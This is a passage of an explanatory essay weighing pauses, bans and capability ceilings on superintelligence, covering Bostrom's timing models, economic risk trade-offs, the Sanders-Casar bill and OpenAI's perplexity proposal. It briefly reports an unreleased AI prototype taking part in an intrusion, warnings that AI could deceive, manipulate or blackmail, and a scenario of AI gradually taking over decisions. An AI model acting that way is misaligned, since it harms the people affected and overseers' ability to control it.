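A developer that pauses alone has only until its rivals catch up, which is usually a few months at most. The many years that Lifland wants would require those rivals to slow down too, and they may refuse.

Even a coordinated pause works only for a limited time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leading developer stops completely while a secret project continues with a tenth as much computing power, the project needs a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 halvings, to catch up. At that rate, it would take about 27 months. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would take about 53 months.

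Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because fewer people would work on these methods and they would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI agents could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts a pause could last for decades. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable, since researchers could make the easiest discoveries then.

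### Overhang

A pause could also make later progress more dangerous. Developers may accumulate chips and ideas that they cannot use for larger training runs during the pause, then use them all at once when it ends. This accumulated potential is called an overhang.

If governments cap the size of training runs for two years while the largest computing clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, the largest cluster will be able to support a run 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times the old limit when the cap lifts. Developers could then go directly to a run of that size, whereas without the cap they would probably have trained a model of intermediate size after the first year and learned from its faults.

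A complete halt to frontier training would be worse in this respect, because better methods would accumulate too. If they halve the computing power needed every eight months, each calculation becomes eight times as effective over two years. Together with the larger clusters, this would allow a jump equivalent to a 50-fold increase in computing power when training resumed. Under a cap on computing power, developers can use better methods as they find them, so only the growth in hardware accumulates. But capability would still rise under a fixed cap, and to prevent that governments would have to halve the cap every eight months.

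Companies might build fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, so the overhang could be smaller than this. But they would still want many chips to run existing models for customers.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. If they doubled it every six months while clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would take almost four years to return to the largest runs their hardware allowed. Developers could examine each new model before training a larger one. Governments could instead limit the growth of the clusters themselves, although this would also restrict harmless uses of AI. In either case, they need to set the rules for ending the pause before it starts, because companies with idle chips will press for a quick return to full speed.

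A waiting period creates much less of an overhang, because companies can keep training larger models while it runs. Each new model has its own waiting period.

### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith argues that people should build the ability to stop AI development even if they haven't decided to use it. Anyone who accepts that humanity might realistically have to slow down to survive should want a way to do so, because without one humanity would die in that case. Someone can accept this argument and still oppose a pause today, since the ability would be worth having in case evidence of danger grows.

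The leading companies have signed an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation.

Carlsmith wants developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before they go on to the next, rather than pause once for a long time and then resume racing. Within a country, they could submit their safety evidence to a neutral body, as aircraft makers do, while still competing and keeping their trade secrets. The body would need standards for permitting development as well as for stopping it. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-proof of safety, because other dangers continue during a delay and each extra month has to do more good than harm.

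Restricting AI development could also do harm. An international system strong enough to stop it everywhere could give dangerous power to whoever controls the system, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Carlsmith suggests that the institutions could have expiry dates, so that governments would have to justify the restrictions again. They would then have to consider the benefits people had missed, including any lives that better AI could have saved.

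## The cost of going without advanced AI

Holding back AI deprives people of the help that more advanced systems would have given them. Roughly 62 million people die each year of disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health. It could also help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

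Advanced AI could also make the economy grow much faster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year if people stay in charge of the economy, and by perhaps 20 to 30 percent if AI runs all of it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Consumption doubles about every 40 years at 1.75 percent growth, and in less than three years at 30 percent.

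They expect the fastest growth only if AI also makes the important decisions, because slow human decisions would hold everything else back. A society that insists on keeping people in charge would therefore give up some of this growth even if it built advanced AI.

### What narrower AI could still provide

If more advanced AI were held back, people could still use existing models to write software and help scientists. Developers could also keep improving narrow AI, meaning systems for a limited range of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that narrow AI alone would raise economic growth by a small to moderate amount.

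A world without superintelligence loses only the benefits that lesser systems would not provide anyway. In ordinary medicine, this loss may be modest at first. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence's treatments would face the same steps unless regulators waived them, and regulators would have special reason to distrust a superintelligence.

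Going without advanced AI probably matters most for ageing. Nobody knows how to reverse it, and the case for accepting a large risk from superintelligence relies mostly on the hope that superintelligence would discover how.

### A dangerous operation

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone alive today is on course to die within decades. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. The surgery might kill the patient immediately. Without it, the risk on any one day is small, but it adds up until the disease is fatal. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

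For his paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, in which only the good of people who exist now or will exist anyway counts. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If it is launched, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

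If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. These are equal when:

x = 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

Launching superintelligence therefore increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent. In general, the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it, assuming no extinction.

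The 97 percent figure changes considerably when the same now-or-never choice is combined with several other assumptions that Bostrom considers in his later models.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97 percent |
| It rises to 1,400 years, but extra years are worth less the longer a life already is | 93 percent |
| It rises to 1,400 years, and people discount future years at 3 percent | 44 percent |
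| It rises to 1,400 years, people discount at 3 percent, and life becomes twice as good | 72 percent |
| Life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years | 33 percent |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 percent a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 years lived today, and 1,400 only about 33. People who discount therefore have much less to gain from gambling on advanced AI. Many philosophers consider discounting irrational, but Bostrom is trying to measure what is good for existing people, and many of them do it.

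All these figures also treat extinction as the worst outcome. A superintelligence that kept people alive in permanent misery or servitude would be worse, and allowing for that would lower the break-even risk. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. The following simplified rule illustrates that choice. It assumes life after a successful launch is so long that people alive today care only about their chance of reaching it.

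Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch now, f the amount by which another year of research would reduce it, and d the chance that a person dies during that year. Someone's chance of reaching the new era is 1 − p if developers launch now, and (1 − d) × (1 − p + f) if they wait a year. Ignoring the tiny product of d and f, waiting is better when:

f / (1 − p) > d

Developers should wait another year as long as the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of surviving a launch today, exceeds the yearly death rate. That rate is about 0.7 percent, with 62 million deaths a year among more than 8 billion people. If the risk is 20 percent and falling by one percentage point a year, the ratio is 0.01/0.8, or 1.25 percent, so they should wait. If the risk falls by only 0.3 points a year, the ratio is about 0.4 percent, so they should launch.

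Bostrom's own timing model is similar, but safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so each year of waiting achieves less than the one before. Developers should launch when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and developers should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. Reaching that level takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent, nine years from 50 percent and 14 years from 80 percent.

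Very fast and very slow research progress both favour an early launch. If research halves the risk every year, developers who start with a 50 percent risk should wait just under four years, because by then little risk remains. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, they should launch at once, since waiting would barely help.

But Bostrom's m₀ is 2.5 percent, more than three times the actual death rate. He gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left on average, which spreads their deaths evenly over time. In reality, most people alive today are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away, so the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Under the simplified rule, a death rate of 2.5 percent would mean launching even when a 20 percent risk was falling by a full percentage point a year.

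If m₀ is 0.7 percent, the wait recommended by Bostrom's formula rises from eight months to about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But even if we count only these people's interests, the best delay would still be years rather than months.

### Reaching capability quickly

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so they make moderate progress. Once they have AGI, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, because they can test it directly and use it in their research. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, returns to its earlier pace for several years, and then becomes very slow.

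If this is right, a month of delay is most useful just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. Bostrom summarises the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would, then pause for a few months or years.

Bostrom also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this case, developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They run a new safety test each time their research has reduced the risk by a fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Developers do best if they launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. He notes that testing is useful only if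 they are willing to let the results change their plans.

The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of rapid progress, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements. His model also places all the risk from AI at launch. Finished systems can do harm before launch, as OpenAI's unreleased research prototype did when it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A far more capable system could be dangerous throughout the pause meant to make it safe. A company that hurried to build it would also need a way to ensure it would then be able to stop.

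Bostrom acknowledges some of these difficulties and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, he would shorten the pause.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered delay from the perspective of total utilitarianism. On this view, a good life adds value no matter who lives it or when, so it is a loss if people who could have had good lives never exist.

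In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people at a time. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that safety still matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would waste at most 1 percent of the available time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

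Under the simplified rule for people now alive, the same reduction in risk, from 20 to 19 percent, justifies a delay of less than two years. The two justified delays differ by a factor of several million, although both calculations include the same risk and the same deaths from old age.

Safety also outweighs speed by a wide margin if people never leave Earth. If 8 billion people live here at any one time for another million years, and each lives for 80 years, about 100 trillion people will live in that period. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then save a trillion future lives on average, compared with the 62 million people who die during a year's delay.

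Bostrom's 2003 paper already said that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today must live long enough to benefit. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about whether it matters that future people come into existence. Some philosophers believe that people have strong reasons to make existing lives better but none to create more happy lives. Still, anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that future generations matter has a reason to be much more patient than the 2026 paper suggests.

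### Economic growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that how much risk the extra wealth from advanced AI is worth depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Under the model, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk (10/1 = 10). Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so the ratio is now about 6, still below 10.

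If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the multiple goes from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should not use the AI at all in either case.

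With a coefficient of 2, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. By Jones's figures, the average American already has six sevenths of that maximum, so no amount of extra consumption could justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven, or about 14 percent.

A rich person gains little from a second house but could gain a great deal from another century of life. Jones finds that if AI reduces mortality, even cautious people may accept a large extinction risk. Bostrom's high break-even figures also depend on AI extending lives.

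Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. In their main example, the AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then builds the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. That limit rises to about 45 percent with a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility) and falls to about 0.001 percent with a coefficient of 2. Growiec and Prettner consider coefficients above 1 realistic and conclude that, in nearly all scenarios, the planner would probably avoid building the AI unless it was almost completely safe.

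These very low limits depend on an assumption about how good life already is. In the model, utility is zero when people consume just enough to stay alive. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. That number would be plausible as yearly consumption in dollars, but not as a multiple of subsistence. At that level, people have almost nothing left to gain from growth. If they consumed 50 times subsistence instead, the planner in the main example would accept a risk of about 9 percent under the same equations.

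That is much less cautious than 0.28 percent, but still below the estimates of roughly 10 to 25 percent that Growiec and Prettner attribute to the heads of leading AI companies. So even with the more generous assumption, faster growth alone would not justify the risk those executives say they are taking. However, the planner's calculation leaves out lower mortality, which Growiec and Prettner agree would count in favour of taking the risk.

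Instead of giving up the technology, the planner could spend more on making it safe. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would sacrifice 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This number should not be taken literally, but it suggests that society should spend far more on safety research before deciding that it must either take the risk or go without the technology.

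### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument for speed depends mainly on the prospect of longer lives, but Bostrom considers the possibility that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence. Suppose people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Deaths during a 50-year wait would then run at today's rate for five years and at about a tenth of that rate for the remaining 45, for a total equal to less than ten years of deaths at today's rate. He agrees that such a prospect could justify launching superintelligence decades later.

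Bostrom does not estimate how likely ordinary medicine or narrow AI is to greatly extend the lives of people now alive, though he thinks it more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. Even a 20 percent chance of a life expectancy of 1,400 years would raise their average without superintelligence from 40 years to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312. That would lower the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice from 97 to 78 percent.

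A society that decided to wait could improve these odds by spending much more on ageing research. This would reduce the harm from delay whatever happened with AI, and it would help most of the people with the strongest reason to want superintelligence soon.

### Children, parents and consent

The best time to launch differs from person to person. By the simplified rule, a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07 percent yearly chance of dying should want to wait as long as a 20 percent risk from launching is falling by at least 0.06 percentage points a year. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to be falling by at least 4 points a year to justify waiting. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

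Old people may be less eager to gamble than their age and health would imply. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over to show that old people still value life. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health, which also suggests that many of them think they have a lot to lose.

People also care about their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That seems right if people only want their relatives to live longer, but many parents also want their children to outlive them and have families of their own. This can still happen after an old person dies, but not after extinction. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that evolution should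 have made people more averse to a risk that everyone dies together than to an equal risk of dying individually.

The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a few people could decide to build superintelligence and put everyone at risk. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if it goes wrong, the other patients on the ward survive. Growiec and Prettner expect company executives or political leaders to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. Pressure from competitors may also make them feel forced to act.

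Unanimous consent is an impossible standard, since it would let any one person veto the technology. Governments already impose risks that some people oppose, such as when they license nuclear power stations. But those risks are tiny compared with those of powerful AI, and voters can replace a government that misjudges them. It is hard to see what would entitle a company to accept a 20 percent chance of killing 8 billion people on the grounds that their average life expectancy would rise. Doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient to raise the patient's life expectancy, even when they are right about the odds.

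People who are dying could reply that they never consented to a delay either, and their complaint is serious because others would be withholding something that might have saved them. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and an early launch risks killing people who would have been willing to wait. A public decision with a date for reconsidering it would at least give both groups a say. A permanent ban would leave those who wanted the technology no later chance to get it.

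## Permanent bans and capability ceilings

Whether a ban on superintelligence lets people build it later depends on what would end the ban. A permanent ban lasts until lawmakers repeal it, while a conditional prohibition lasts until someone shows that certain conditions hold. A capability ceiling forbids only AI above an agreed level of ability, which the parties may later agree to raise.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, points out in the magazine Persuasion that its signatories include both Susan Rice, a former national security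 adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. If a tenth of AI researchers still objected, people would disagree about whether the consensus was broad.

The condition for lifting a ban can also be purely political. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Congress can end any ban by passing another law, so this condition mainly signals that the sponsors expect the moratorium to end.

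OpenAI's November proposal combines a ceiling ("evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people") with safety conditions at each threshold. *Governance of superintelligence*, by the company's leaders in 2023, suggested a limit on how much capability could grow each year, which would delay superintelligence but, unlike a ceiling, could not prevent it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

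Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it about three weeks later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes existing models. Their later press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed this to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions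 also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, even if it is worse than people at most other things.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so regulators would need earlier signs. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons, so some existing models may already have one of these characteristics. This part of the bill could take effect long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

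The pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is now a low threshold: the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice as many. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways developers correct a model's bad behaviour, so the pause could stop much of the safety work that a delay is supposed to allow.

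The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If methods improve at the rate Carlsmith cites, the head would have to cut it by almost two thirds each time to keep pace.

Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The bill has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled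 Congress.

### Why alignment might not be enough

Most supporters of a ban fear that superintelligence would be misaligned. OpenAI worries that people may be unable to control what they can't understand, a concern that would remain even if alignment were perfect.

Suppose a government asks an aligned superintelligence to reduce poverty, and the system produces a plan with a million connected decisions. Many of these involve trade-offs that no minister has thought about, so the ministers have no intentions for the system to follow. They can ask for a summary, but the system has to choose what to leave out, and they cannot check its choices. They can reject the plan, but they are unlikely to if earlier plans have worked well and the economy depends on them. After some years, the system is deciding nearly everything, although nobody wanted it to take over and it never disobeyed an order.

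One could reply that a perfectly aligned system would notice this. If people wanted to stay in control, it would propose only plans they could follow and warn them when they were becoming too dependent. This is a good reply if alignment is perfect, but people would then get little more from the system than from a less intelligent one. With a ceiling, they also wouldn't have to rely on the system to restrain itself, which is hard to check in a system they don't understand.

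People already keep some control over systems that nobody fully understands, such as the world's financial system. However, those systems consist largely of people, who work at human speed and can explain their own part. OpenAI's argument shows that alignment might not be enough, but it doesn't show at what point people would lose control. "Relative to people" is also vague, because a level of intelligence that a team of experts with good AI tools can supervise may be far beyond an ordinary voter.

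### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Developers can only agree on a ceiling if they can measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring it with perplexity alongside other tests.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose the test text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

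OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which is about 1.04 in the example and 0 for a perfect predictor. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

Pachocki associates this seemingly modest improvement with large changes in ability. He writes that OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. This uncertainty makes it hard to know where to set a ceiling, but it is also a reason to have one, because developers who can't predict what the next step will bring should prepare before they take it.

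Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they pass it, such as finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. He named neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Constantin adds in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

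Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 8. The other divides it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. The second model looks better, although both predicted the word equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, which would give both models the same score.

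This would not solve the whole problem, because companies also train on different data and use different test texts. OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code. Microsoft got permission to use it and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, which also uses OpenAI's tokens, so its score can be compared directly with OpenAI's. But if every company used the same published text, some might train on it and score well through memorisation.

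A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Models solve many more problems when they reason at length before answering, but Pachocki acknowledges that this does not lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A ceiling slightly above GPT-4's level might therefore have allowed almost all the progress of those years. Developers who reached it could have used their computing power for reinforcement learning instead of more pretraining.

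Equal drops in the score are also not equal gains in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach 0, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half.

Still, perplexity has an advantage over the computing threshold in the Sanders bill because it also reflects improvements in training methods. It could be useful as a warning that a new model may have surprising abilities, but a ceiling would also need tests of what the finished system can do.

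### The case for never building it

Calls to give up dangerous technology are older than today's AI companies. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction that had once required a state. He proposed relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Researchers continued in all three fields, and the disasters he feared have not happened so far. This is a reason to be careful about giving up broad fields of research early, but most supporters of a ban today want to forbid only superintelligence. Their case for making the ban permanent has three premises:

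1. People may never find a way to control superintelligence.
2. The first serious failure may be final.
3. Temporary limits are likely to give way too soon.

Miotti writes that there is "no technical solution in sight" to the problem of control. Even Pachocki, whose company is building ever more capable AI, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Both are describing the present, which supports a prohibition until someone solves the problem, and a permanent one only if nobody ever will. OpenAI's argument about understanding comes closer to supporting a permanent ban, because better alignment would not remove the difficulty, though people might become better at understanding such systems.

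The premise that losing control would be final is stronger. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, which they can't do if the first failure ends human control. Every new system would also have to be safe. If each new superintelligent system independently had a 1 percent chance of permanently taking control, the chance that at least one of a hundred would do so would be about 63 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to lift a ban because one company has built one safe system.

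But a ban has to hold every year too. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of failing within 69 years. A failed ban would be less harmful than a failed superintelligence, especially if researchers had used the time to learn about control. This is a good reason to continue safety research even under a ban meant to be permanent.

Temporary limits may fail because the evidence for safety will probably be ambiguous enough for officials to yield to companies with idle chips. Lawmakers would at least have to repeal a permanent ban openly. This advantage is modest, though, since a legislature that wants superintelligence can repeal a permanent ban as easily as a conditional one.

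### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

The most far-reaching objection is that a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as one, alongside extinction. Humanity stagnates in this sense if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. If people could reach it only with superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would deprive them of most of what they could have achieved, even if nobody died as a result.

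Supporters of a ban can reply that narrow AI would stay legal. Casar, for example, says that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Scientists could still make progress with narrow tools, though more slowly, and by Bostrom's own earlier reasoning the loss from a delay of even thousands of years is small compared with the time available. The objection succeeds in full only if superintelligence is the only route to most of humanity's potential.

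A ban can also be repealed, and one that later generations are free to lift does not belong in Bostrom's category, which includes only permanent losses. But a ban may become permanent if the institutions that enforce it grow too powerful to remove. Suppose this has a 10 percent chance of happening and would destroy most of humanity's potential. By Bostrom's standard, the ban would then be worthwhile only if it reduced other existential risks by more than ten percentage points. The objection is therefore strongest against a worldwide ban that nobody could reverse.

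Other dangers would remain, and superintelligence might have helped to prevent them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30. At that rate, such a catastrophe would be more likely than not within about 2,100 years. Ord's number is a personal judgement, and narrow AI could help reduce the risk by speeding up vaccine development. But if the risk persists, it matters much more for a ban that lasts millennia than for one that lasts decades. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI was higher, at 1 in 10, so his estimates are not an argument for building superintelligence quickly.

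### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

A ban that lasted for centuries might also require oppressive surveillance. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

Bostrom examined the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used one, and police could have prevented this only by watching everyone. Bostrom described how a "high-tech panopticon", in which each person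 wears a device with cameras and microphones, could prevent the destruction, but he warned that a tyrant could use it.

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence does not yet require monitoring private homes. Miotti points out that training a frontier model takes rare chips and data centres that use as much power as small cities, so governments can monitor the industry instead. How they would monitor it across borders is a separate problem.

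But he also expects this to become harder, perhaps within a few years. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every eight months for ten years, it would fall about 33,000-fold. Training that now takes 100,000 chips would then take three. If a ban also discouraged research on better methods, the computing power needed would fall much more slowly, but it would probably still fall. A ban may therefore be compatible with ordinary freedoms for a decade or two but not for a century, which supports a long prohibition more than a permanent one.

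### How earlier prohibitions ended

Opponents of even a temporary restriction often fear that it would become permanent, while supporters of a permanent one have to worry that it would not last. Four restrictions on biology give some evidence about both concerns. They were not a random sample, so they can suggest why some restrictions last and others don't, but not how likely a restriction is to last.

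| Restriction | What people gave up | Who could cheat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Any well-equipped microbiology laboratory | Ended after seven months; safety rules replaced it |
| US funding pause on risky virus research, 2014–17 | Federal money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Grant holders who misdescribed their work; private and foreign funders were outside the rules | Ended after about three years; case-by-case review replaced it |
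| Limits on heritable genome editing | A way for some couples to avoid passing on a genetic disease | Fertility clinics and individual researchers | Still in force in most countries; one known breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Weapons of doubtful military value | Any state with a vaccine industry | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody could force them to, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed the pause. The scientists knew each other, depended on the same few funders and knew when a decision would be made. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier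 experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin from modified bacteria, so the pause had done little harm to medicine.

Compliance slipped once money and prestige were at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to isolate the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

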